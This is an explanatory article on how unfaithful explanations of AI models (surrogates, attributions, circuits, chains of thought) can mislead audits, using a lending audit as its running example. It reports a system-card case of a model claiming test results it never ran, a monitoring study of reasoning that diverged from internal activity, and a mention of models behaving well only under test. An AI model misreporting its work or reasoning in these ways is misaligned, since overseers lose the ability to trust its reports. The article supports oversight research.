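# How much infidelity an explanation can have before oversight decisions based on it fail

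## Explanations as evidence for deployment and audit decisions

An explanation of an AI model is a simpler account of the model that people read in its place. It may be a list of the inputs that most affected a decision, a small decision tree that imitates a large network, a diagram of part of the network, or a paragraph a language model writes to explain its answer. Companies, auditors and regulators use explanations to decide whether a model may be deployed or stay in use. Explanations leave things out, because one that matched the model exactly would usually be as hard to read as the model. The difference between an explanation and the model is the explanation's infidelity, and the practical problem is how much infidelity there can be before decisions based on the explanation fail.

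Reviewers rely on explanations because other ways of checking a model are limited. They can read a linear regression directly, since each coefficient has a plain meaning, but a large neural network can have billions of parameters that interact in non-linear ways. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial supervision, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. Testing the model on examples helps, but the results cover only the cases that someone thought to test. Often the reviewer has no access to the model. Half of the respondents to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority only partially understood the AI they used, because other firms had built it. Supervisors still have to judge the model, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor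 is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand.

The same need arises outside banking supervision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the misleading feature behind a model's mistake. They also discuss US lending law, under which a creditor that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Anyone who acts on a wrong explanation in these cases treats the patient, fixes the model or judges the lender on the wrong grounds.

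### Four kinds of explanation

A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to reproduce the outputs of a complex one. Some surrogates approximate the whole model. For example, a decision tree with a dozen branches might approve and reject nearly the same loan applications as a neural network. Others, called local surrogates, approximate the model only near a single case. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many slightly altered copies of one application, records the complex model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients show which features moved the output near that case.

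An attribution scores each input feature by its importance to one output. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used method, divides a prediction among the features. In one version, the analyst starts from a reference case, such as an applicant whom the lender approved, and switches the features one at a time to the values of the applicant in question. Each feature's score is the average change in output when it is switched, taken over all possible orders of switching. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, a customer might be told that driving history had a 40% impact on an insurance premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Surrogates and attributions overlap, since many people read the coefficients of a LIME surrogate as importance scores.

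A circuit is a part of a network that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given task. For example, they might propose that a few dozen components of a language model together compare two numbers. They test this by removing or replacing components and observing how the output changes.

The last kind, stated reasons, exists only for models that produce language. It includes a model's chain of thought, which is the working it writes out before its answer, and any justification it gives afterwards. Reviewers already use this material as evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating AI companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

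### Fidelity, accuracy, plausibility and stability

Fidelity is how closely the content of an explanation matches the model it explains. Many sources call it faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that this word leaves open what has to match. Fidelity is easier to define for surrogates. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines it as agreement between surrogate and model under a stated evaluation distribution, meaning a set of inputs and the weight given to each. One surrogate can therefore have several fidelity scores, depending on whose applications the analyst counts and how heavily.

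Accuracy differs from fidelity because it compares the model with the world. Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects every applicant under 25. A surrogate that also rejects them all has perfect fidelity for these applicants because it copies the error, which is what an auditor wants. A surrogate that corrected the error would predict repayment better than the model does, but it would be worse evidence about the model. Burger insists that analysts assess fidelity and accuracy separately, since a surrogate can faithfully reproduce a flawed model.

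In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness. Their example is a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on explanations written by humans. The generator learns to produce similar explanations, but nothing in its training ties them to the model's actual reasoning. It could attribute an applicant's rejection to high debt when the model had relied on their postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where the explanation has legal consequences. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such an explanation can hide a model's dependence on a spurious correlation or on evidence that does not support its answer, which is a risk for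 any reviewer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a coding session in which an early version of the model had no means of running code. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two candidate strategies, and wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had run neither. The sentence reads exactly like an honest engineer's note, so nothing in its style would have alerted a reviewer. Conversely, an attribution that ranks the make of an applicant's phone first looks absurd but may be correct, so a reviewer who discards it for looking absurd may lose a valid finding.

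An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone repeats or slightly changes the procedure that produced it. Burger measured how far stability can diverge from fidelity by fitting local surrogates for 250 individual cases to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest used six features from US census data. When Burger drew a second fitting sample from the same pool of records, the surrogates' average squared disagreement with the model stayed at 0.00642, but the feature with the largest coefficient changed in 8.0% of cases. An auditor who ran the procedure once could not have detected this from the fidelity score. Perfect stability doesn't guarantee fidelity either, since a program that gave "income" as the reason for every decision would be perfectly stable but wrong whenever something else had decided the outcome.

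A very accurate model can still have unstable explanations. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports unstable or empty explanations even where the model's AUC, a standard measure of how well it ranks cases, was close to perfect.

### Claims about behaviour, reliance and mechanism

Before checking an explanation, people have to decide what kind of claim about the model it is. A behavioural claim concerns what the model outputs on given inputs, for example that it rejects applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income. A reliance claim concerns which features the output depends on, for example that the model uses debt and income but not postcode. A mechanism claim concerns how the model computes its output internally. Explanations rarely specify which kind of claim is intended. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a reader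 can take a highlighted set of features to mean that the prediction depends on them or that they would be enough to support it without the rest, which are different claims.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. For example, in a file of past applicants, the people who own a home might be exactly those who have held their job for more than five years. If the model uses home ownership and the surrogate uses length of employment, they agree on every applicant in the file, so the behavioural claim is true there even though the reliance claim is false. Nobody will notice the difference until a tenant who has held a job for more than five years applies.

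Real data produce a milder version of the same effect. In Burger's experiment, shuffling the values of each feature independently before fitting changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, while the average squared disagreement rose only from 0.00642 to 0.00656. Burger does not conclude that one set of coefficients must be wrong, since two linear approximations can pick up different aspects of a non-linear model. But an auditor cannot tell from the disagreement score which features the model uses.

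A reviewer can also mispredict a model's decisions when the explanation is faithful. A list may correctly name debt and income as everything the model uses, but the reviewer may still think the model's debt limit is 50% of income when it is 40%. The reviewer will then make a wrong prediction for every applicant whose debt falls between those two figures.

Mechanism claims can be false even when behaviour and reliance match everywhere. Suppose that, according to the explanation, the network divides debt by income and rejects the applicant if the result is above 0.4. The network may instead subtract the logarithm of income from the logarithm of debt and compare the difference with the logarithm of 0.4. The explanation would then be wrong about the computation, although both procedures give identical decisions from identical features for any positive amounts. A correct description of a circuit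 can also lead to wrong predictions about decisions. For example, a circuit may compute the ratio as described, but another component may override it for self-employed applicants. A reviewer who used the description to predict decisions about those applicants would get them wrong.

Much current auditing does not examine how models work internally, and some audit papers state this limit explicitly. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audits hiring systems built on language models by checking whether the systems' assessments of candidates are consistent with the resumes and with the permissions in force. It calls this consistency "fidelity" and states that the audit does not establish whether an explanation represents the model's internal computation.

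Anthropic examined the model's internal activity so that it would not have to depend on the model's written thinking being faithful. Its researchers used a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes in words the network's internal activity at one point in a text. A second AI system then searched for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written, mostly in transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and people reviewed the findings. In one pattern, the model wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the descriptions suggested that it had already decided to take it. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have been right about what the model did but wrong about how it reached that decision. This conclusion depends on the tool, whose descriptions are themselves explanations and are not perfectly faithful. Anthropic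 did not consider the patterns it found to be signs of significant misalignment.

Which claim has to be true depends on the decision. An auditor comparing approval rates needs the behavioural claim, while one who suspects that a lender is using a forbidden characteristic needs the reliance claim. A reviewer judging whether good behaviour under test will continue afterwards needs the mechanism claim, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could produce the same results.

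### False clearance and false alarm

A reviewer who works from an explanation either approves the model or stops it. The decision is correct if the same reviewer, applying the same standard, would have made it with full knowledge of the model. A false clearance is approving a model that should have been stopped, and a false alarm is stopping one that should have been approved.

Credit notices, for example, can lead to a false clearance. The US requires creditors to state their reasons for refusing credit, partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues observe that if the notice does not have to be faithful, a creditor can give an innocuous reason when the actual basis was a protected characteristic, and whoever checks the notice will find nothing wrong. A false alarm can occur when an attribution method happens to rank postcode first the one time the auditor runs it. The auditor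 treats postcode as a proxy for race and stops a model that barely uses postcode.

An unfaithful explanation does not always lead to a false clearance or a false alarm. A surrogate that misstated the interest rates a lender offers would do no harm in an audit of who gets approved. Neither error rate is informative without the other, since a reviewer can avoid every false clearance by stopping every model. That policy has drawbacks too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some supervisors have begun to recognise that overly strict demands for explainability could hold back useful innovation, and argue that a complex model with superior performance may help a bank manage its risks better, provided there are adequate safeguards. The two errors also often harm different people. In lending, a false clearance mainly harms the applicants whom the model treats badly, while a false alarm harms the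 lender and the borrowers whom a better model would have served.

### The lending example

A lender buys a model that approves or rejects loan applications, and commissions an audit of it. The auditor must determine whether the model's approval rates differ too much between two groups, which make up 90% and 10% of applicants. The gap is the larger group's approval rate minus the smaller group's, and the auditor has set in advance the largest gap that may pass.

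The vendor will not release the model. Instead, it supplies a small decision tree as a surrogate and reports that the tree and the model made the same decision on 98% of 10,000 past applications. The auditor knows each applicant's group, so they can run the tree on all 10,000 applications and compute the gap from its decisions. The audit depends only on the behavioural claim that the tree approves the same people as the model, so the tree need not use the same features.

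US credit rules do not require this audit, so the lender commissions it in the example. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that test, a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. The bureau also stated in *12 CFR Part 1002* that the act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A lender may still want to know its own gap, for policy reasons or because it expects the law to change again.

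Of the 10,000 applications, 9,000 come from the larger group and 1,000 from the smaller. The tree and the model disagree on 200, but the auditor can't tell from the vendor's figure which 200. The gap computed from the tree is within the limit. The auditor has to decide whether 98% agreement is enough to approve the model based on that gap.

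## Agreement between a surrogate and the model

The vendor's 98% figure is label agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same decision. An auditor needs only the two lists of decisions to compute it. But many models calculate a probability before they decide, and measures that use the probability can rank surrogates quite differently than label agreement does.

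### Four measures of agreement

Suppose the lending model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay and approves anyone at 0.5 or above. Write $f(x)$ for the model's probability for applicant $x$ and $g(x)$ for the surrogate's. Squared disagreement is the average squared difference between them:

$$D(g,f)=\mathbb{E}\left[(g(X)-f(X))^2\right]$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly the surrogate's probabilities would serve in place of the model's. With two possible outcomes, it is the average over applicants of

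$$f(x)\log\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}+(1-f(x))\log\frac{1-f(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

Both measures are zero when the probabilities match everywhere. Three invented applicants show how they differ from label agreement and from each other.

| Applicant | Model | Surrogate | Same decision? | Squared disagreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.49 | No | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.41 |
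| C | 0.60 | 0.99 | Yes | 0.15 | 1.18 |

Label agreement counts only applicant A as an error, although the model and the surrogate give A almost equal probabilities, and it leaves out the large differences for B and C. Squared disagreement doesn't take the cut-off into account, so A, the only applicant whose decision would change, adds almost nothing to it. It also doesn't distinguish between errors in different directions. A surrogate whose default probabilities are too low for everyone can score the same as one whose probabilities are too low for half the applicants and equally too high for the rest, even though only the first would distort an overall approval rate much. KL divergence is far higher for C than for B, because the surrogate gives C almost no chance of default while the model gives a 40% chance. A few cases like C can dominate the average even if no decision changes. KL divergence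 also depends on which of the two models comes first in the formula.

R-squared divides the squared disagreement by the variance of the model's own outputs:

$$R^2=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(X))}$$

An R-squared of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the model's average output for everyone. R-squared doesn't show the absolute size of the errors, because it divides the mean squared disagreement by the variance of the model's outputs. A mean squared disagreement of 0.004 gives an R-squared of 0.9 where that variance is 0.04, but only 0.2 where it is 0.005. Some researchers report the squared correlation instead, which leaves out even more, since a surrogate whose probabilities were always half the model's would get a perfect score.

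A surrogate can also get a high agreement score without copying the model. If a model approves 97% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone will agree with it 97% of the time. Accurate models also agree because they give the same right answers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three independently trained classifiers that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The 75% and 95% classifiers must agree on at least 70% of cases, while the 55% and 95% classifiers can agree on at most 60%. To separate this kind of agreement from copying, Stanton and colleagues fit a second surrogate, by the same procedure, to a different model trained independently for the same task. If the second surrogate matches the original model just as well as the first does, the first one's score is no evidence that it learned anything particular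 to that model.

Even a surrogate as complex as the model usually disagrees with it on some inputs. Stanton and colleagues trained neural networks to copy other networks of the same design. On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with the one it copied more than 99% of the time. On photographs in 100 categories, a larger network agreed far less often, even with extra training images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also reports that agreement was always below 100%. An auditor should therefore expect a small decision tree to disagree with a neural network on some inputs, and has to find out which ones.

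### The inputs behind the score

Every one of these scores depends on the evaluation distribution. Burger makes this explicit with an identity. Split the inputs into separate regions $A_1,\dots,A_K$, and let $\mu(A_k)$ be the share of the evaluation inputs that fall in region $A_k$. Then

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f)$$

The overall disagreement is the sum of the regional disagreements, each multiplied by its region's share of the inputs. Label agreement and average KL divergence follow the same rule. R-squared does not, because the variance differs between regions.

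In the lender's file, 90% of the applications come from the larger group and 10% from the smaller. An overall agreement of 98% could mean 98% agreement in both groups, or 100% in the larger group and 80% in the smaller, since 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80% = 98%.

Burger measured the same effect around individual cases. The model was a small neural network that told apart two interlocking crescents formed by 2,000 artificial points. Burger picked 50 places near the network's decision boundary, where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Burger then scattered 3,000 random points around each place, fitted a logistic regression to the network's decisions on them, and scored this surrogate on another 4,500 points scattered in the same way.

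| Distance from the place explained | Share of points | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogates disagreed with the model about twice as much near the points they were supposed to explain as they did overall. At those points, the surrogate's probability differed from the model's by 0.19 on average. The overall score hardly reflects this because few of the random points land nearby. Adding features would make the imbalance worse. With ten features and the same scatter, fewer than one point in a hundred million would fall within 0.3 of the centre, although an analyst would then probably choose a larger radius.

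The last column of the table allows for how hard the model is to imitate. Target-Model Skill, Burger's own measure, compares the surrogate with a reference predictor $r$:

$$\mathrm{TMS}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

A skill of 1 means that the surrogate agrees exactly with the model, 0 means that it is as far off as the reference, and a negative value means that it is further off. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average probability over the points used for fitting. The surrogates scored 0.742 overall but only 0.258 within 0.3 of the inputs being explained, where their error was on average about a quarter lower than the constant's.

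Skill depends on the reference, but even a simple reference can be informative. For yes-or-no decisions, squared disagreement equals the rate of disagreement. If the lender's model approved 97% of applicants, a surrogate that approved everyone would disagree with it on 3%. The vendor's tree disagrees on 2%, so its skill relative to that surrogate would be only 1 − 2/3, or one third.

Burger's experiment was a hard test because the surrogates had to fit a curved boundary with a straight one, and Burger weighted all the points equally in fitting, whereas LIME gives more weight to the closest ones. The size of the drop may not carry over to other models. But a small change would reverse the decision for applicants near a cut-off, so they have more use for a local explanation than most.

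### Fidelity that differs between groups

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for the uneven agreement that the lender's auditor has to worry about by comparing fidelity between the sexes or between racial groups. They used four datasets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature.

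The largest shortfall came from LIME explanations of the neural network that predicted bar exam results. Their overall fidelity was 93.5% by AUC, which here measures how well the surrogates rank the cases that the network labels positive above the rest. Label agreement for the worst-served of five racial groups was 21.4 percentage points below the average, and the worst-served group's AUC was 9.8 points below the average. A decision tree used as a surrogate for the whole network, as in the lender's audit, fell 11.5 points short for its worst-served group.

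Such gaps do not always appear. When the model was a logistic regression, no group's label agreement was more than 3.7 points below the average. Fidelity can also be low but similar across groups. The tree that copied the neural network for intensive care had an AUC of only 73.4%, but its label agreement for the worse-served sex was 1.1 points below average. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to the difference between groups.

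Balagopalan and colleagues found that the worst-served group was not always the minority, so checking only the smallest group can miss it. Their income data seem to contain an example. For LIME and the neural network, label agreement differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, the average lies closer to the larger group's figure, so these numbers fit only if the worse-served sex made up about two thirds of the records.

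SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because a case's SHAP scores add up to the model's output for that case. Balagopalan and colleagues scored local explanations only at the case itself, so agreement was certain. When they limited SHAP to a subset of the features, gaps appeared.

They also tried to close the gaps by refitting LIME's local models with extra weight on the examples those models had first got wrong. This helped on three of the four datasets for the neural network, though differences of one or two points remained. Balancing the groups in the trees' training data did little overall. Making the bar exam network itself fairer reduced the tree's average gap in label agreement between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the network then predicted a pass for over 99% of students, which almost any surrogate can copy.

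In a simulation of law school admissions, larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger differences in how often an admissions officer decided correctly. Balagopalan and colleagues estimated that the fidelity gaps would lead to wrong decisions for more than 200 of 60,000 applicants. The simulation is weak evidence about real officers because its assumptions about how people react to explanations came from studies of a different task. The measured fidelity gaps do not depend on those assumptions.

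### What a close surrogate can leave out

A surrogate with high overall agreement can still miss the part of a model's behaviour that made the model worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025; revised February 2026) measures how nearly linear a network's behaviour is with a linearity score, the R-squared between the network's outputs and those of the best linear surrogate. A network that predicted medical insurance costs scored 0.92, which most readers would take as a close match.

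Eshbaugh then compared the predictions with the real costs. The R-squared was 0.87 for the network, 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained on the real costs, and 0.67 for the surrogate. Although the surrogate matched the network closely, it predicted the costs less accurately than the linear regression.

A surrogate is supposed to copy the model's mistakes, so lower accuracy alone does not show that it is unfaithful. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, a linear fit to the network and a linear fit to the real costs would coincide in a large sample. The surrogate's extra error must therefore come from linear errors in the network that it reproduced, or from the particular samples and fitting. In either case, a reviewer who judged the network by its surrogate would conclude that ordinary regression does better, and might stop the most accurate of the three models because of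 a false alarm.

In another experiment, Eshbaugh used California house prices and trained the models only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's R-squared with the network was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. A reviewer who had seen only the score for the middle would have trusted the surrogate too much for the poorest areas. In the top tenth, the network's root-mean-square error was 0.086 higher than the surrogate's, whereas in the middle it was 0.199 lower. The reviewer could not have detected this decline in the network's performance from the fidelity score.

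### From an average score to the case at hand

People often have to decide about one applicant or one patient, and the usual evidence for a local explanation is a fidelity score averaged over many cases. Whether that score supports the explanation depends partly on how the explanation came about. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To make the altered copies of a case, LIME splits it into components that a person can understand, such as the words in a text, and removes some of them at random. A copy $z$ of case $x$ receives the weight

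$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $d(x,z)$ is the distance between copy and case, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then selects a few components and finds the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2$$

Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest estimating how closely the explanation matches the model on altered copies of that case and showing the user the result.

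*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a project on energy systems, uses much the same approach. It computes each local surrogate's R-squared on the altered copies, averages it over all test cases, and takes a high value to mean that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. This inference depends on several premises, any of which can be false.

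One premise of an agreement score is that the surrogate did not learn from the inputs used to score it. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) write that they know of no implementation of LIME that sets aside separate perturbed copies of an input for testing. A surrogate can therefore overfit a small sample of copies and score higher than it would on new ones. Similarly, if the lender's vendor built the tree from the same 10,000 applications on which it reports 98% agreement, the figure is probably too high. The lender's auditor could easily check by measuring agreement on new applications.

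The altered copies must also resemble the cases the explanation is for. In a test on US census data with five numerical features, Burger added random noise to real records and found that about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. LIME's own sampler, on a different set of six features, produced almost no impossible records, but a detector flagged 36% of them as unusual, compared with 10% of real records. Agreement on impossible or very rare people is weak evidence of agreement on real applicants. Someone testing how a model handles strange inputs might want such records, but would need to report that the score applies to those inputs.

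Han and colleagues showed that LIME, a common version of SHAP and six other methods all fit a simple model around a case, differing only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. They also proved that if the model being explained is too complex for any simple model of the chosen kind to match everywhere, then every such explanation, however well it fits in one neighbourhood, fits badly in some other. The theorem does not identify the bad neighbourhood, which may contain no real applicants, so an analyst still has to check the neighbourhood that matters.

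Even a fair test on the right population supports only a claim about a rate. If the auditor draws applications at random and finds 98% agreement, the next application drawn the same way has roughly a 98% chance of agreement, however erratic the model is. But the applicant at hand might be 23 and self-employed, and the sample might contain nobody similar. To apply the result to that applicant, the auditor has to assume that the model treats similar people similarly. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about explanations themselves in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* When a model can be arbitrarily complex, several common kinds of local explanation place no useful limit on its predictions for other inputs, and no finite number of explanations changes this. The same kinds of explanation become informative if the user knows, for example, that the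 model's output cannot change abruptly or that a decision tree is shallow. A vendor could provide that information without releasing the model, but the auditor would need a way to verify it.

If the auditor can obtain the model's output for the applicant, they can check directly whether the surrogate agrees with it, without extrapolating from other cases. This check covers only the output. SHAP passes it automatically, as Balagopalan and colleagues found, even if a reader draws the wrong conclusions from its scores.

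The remaining premise is that a surrogate that matches the model's outputs also gives the right reasons. Burger's census experiment is evidence against this, because shuffling the features before fitting changed the top-ranked feature in a fifth of cases. Shuffling only the numerical features changed the top feature in 16.4% of cases, and shuffling only the categorical ones in 17.6%, again with almost no effect on squared disagreement. For the case being explained, the shuffled versions were slightly closer to the model than the original surrogate was. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature changed in 90% of cases, but disagreement rose from 0.0064 to 0.0172, so a reviewer comparing the scores would have had some warning.

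In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested the same premise on eleven language models, to learn when a model open to inspection can stand in for a closed one. On yes-or-no questions about a short passage, they compared how strongly each pair of models favoured one answer. They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how far that preference moved. The median squared correlation was 0.718 for the preferences, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Much of the agreement on preferences came from the models choosing the same answers. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", the figures were 0.498 for preferences and 0.428 for sentence deletions. Among those that both models also got right, the order reversed, to 0.214 and 0.559. Output agreement can therefore understate as well as overstate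 how far two models share reasons. These models were not fitted to copy each other, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a tree or a LIME surrogate.

*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), however, compared many surrogates of computer simulations and found that those with similar prediction errors tended to rank the features similarly. It argues that when diverse surrogates both predict well and agree on the important features, they are unlikely to share an accidental error. This is a reasonable argument for fitting several surrogates instead of one. It is weaker when two features nearly always occur together, because every surrogate may then rely on the one that is easier to use, even if the original model relies on the other.

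The lender's auditor does not need this last premise, since the audit only concerns whom the model approves. For this audit, the vendor should report agreement separately for each group, on applications not used to fit the tree. It should also count wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately, because they have opposite effects on a group's approval rate.

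## Fidelity of feature attributions and selected reasons

An attribution or a list of reasons makes no predictions, so an auditor cannot compare it with the model's predictions as they would a surrogate. Researchers instead change the input and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. If an explanation attributes a rejection to low income, for example, raising the applicant's income should make rejection less likely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the field, finds that measures of faithfulness for attributions generally work this way but vary more than those for surrogates. Two standard measures can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

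### Four measures

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of default it assigns when it rejects a loan application. An attribution gives each feature $j$ an importance score $\phi_j$. A list of reasons, which researchers call a rationale, is a set $R$ of features without individual importance scores. An analyst can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the few features with the highest importance scores.

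*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats the attribution as a prediction of how far the score will fall when the analyst subtracts some amount $I$ from the input. Explanation infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

The term $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of each feature's importance times the amount subtracted from that feature. An infidelity of zero is best.

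*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process text, introduced two measures for rationales. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only the features in $R$ left, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features taken out. Then

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the listed features alone keep the model's score nearly as high as the full input does, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the model's score falls a long way when those features are removed.

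Faithfulness correlation comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). The analyst picks many sets $S$ of the same size, replaces the features in each set with baseline values, and correlates the fall in the model's score with the total importance of the replaced features:

$$\mathrm{FC}(\phi)=\mathrm{Corr}_S\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\right)$$

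The best possible value is 1.

### Opposite rankings for one applicant

Shanklin and colleagues give an example of a rejected applicant with four problems on their record: a short credit history, high utilisation (they have used most of their available credit), a past delinquency, and many recent credit inquiries. The model's score is the log-odds of default. Compared with an approved applicant who has none of these problems, the delinquency adds 3 to the score and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high utilisation add 4, but only when they occur together. The four problems add 9.5 in total.

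There are two natural attributions for this applicant. The version of SHAP that starts from a reference applicant divides the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each. The other attribution gives each factor the full amount by which the score would fall if that factor alone were at the reference value, so history and utilisation get 4 each. Delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5 in both. The table shows infidelity and faithfulness correlation for both attributions, replacing either one factor or two at a time.

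| Attribution | Infidelity, single factors | Infidelity, pairs | Faithfulness correlation, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect divided (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | 2.00 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Effect of each factor alone (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | 0.00 | 2.67 | −0.34 |

When the analyst replaces one factor at a time, the second attribution ranks first on infidelity, with a perfect score. It ranks last on faithfulness correlation, with a negative value, because it gives history and utilisation the highest total of any pair, 8, although replacing that pair lowers the model's score the least. The two attributions no longer differ on infidelity when the analyst replaces pairs.

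Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank rationales for this applicant differently. Suppose one rationale consists of delinquency and inquiries, and another of history and delinquency. The first has the better sufficiency score, 4 against 6.5, because a short history adds nothing once utilisation is back at the reference value. The second has the better comprehensiveness score, 7 against 5.5, because removing history also removes the joint effect. *ERASER* uses probabilities instead of log-odds, but the rankings would be the same, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability.

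Shanklin and colleagues use another model with four features to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict. Of three attributions, the one with an infidelity of 0 did worst on the other two measures. The model was fairly ordinary, in that adding a feature never lowered its score.

### Inputs with features removed

To calculate any of these measures, the analyst needs the model's score for an altered input. Most models cannot skip a feature, so the analyst has to delete words, black out pixels or substitute baseline values. This can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. For example, setting an applicant's number of credit cards to zero while leaving their card balance at $5,000 creates a record that no real applicant could have. If the model's score then changes, the analyst cannot tell whether the number of cards mattered or the model was responding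 erratically to an impossible record.

The distortion can make an explanation look more or less faithful than it is. If a text classifier loses confidence whenever words are missing, nearly any rationale will look comprehensive, but even a good one will look insufficient because the few words left do not form a normal sentence. The baseline can also hide a feature, because blacking out a patch that was already black changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on that patch being black.

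A developer could raise an explanation's fidelity score without making the explanation more faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tested an algorithm for gaming the *ERASER* measures. On a dataset about clinical trials, it raised the comprehensiveness of one kind of explanation from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's score on its task stayed at 58.2. Task scores come from complete texts, so they don't reveal a change in how a model treats incomplete ones. The comprehensiveness of random explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.65. An auditor who also asked the developer for a random explanation's score would have noticed the problem, because the real explanation did no better.

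Another response, used in a procedure called ROAR, is to retrain the model on inputs without the features, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained model is not the one under audit, and it may have learned to use other features in place of the missing ones.

### The choices behind each measure

According to Shanklin and colleagues, every measure of this kind involves three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The choices behind the four measures above are as follows.

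| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The score falls by the predicted amount | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at baseline values | The score falls more for sets with higher total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls a long way | Single comparison |
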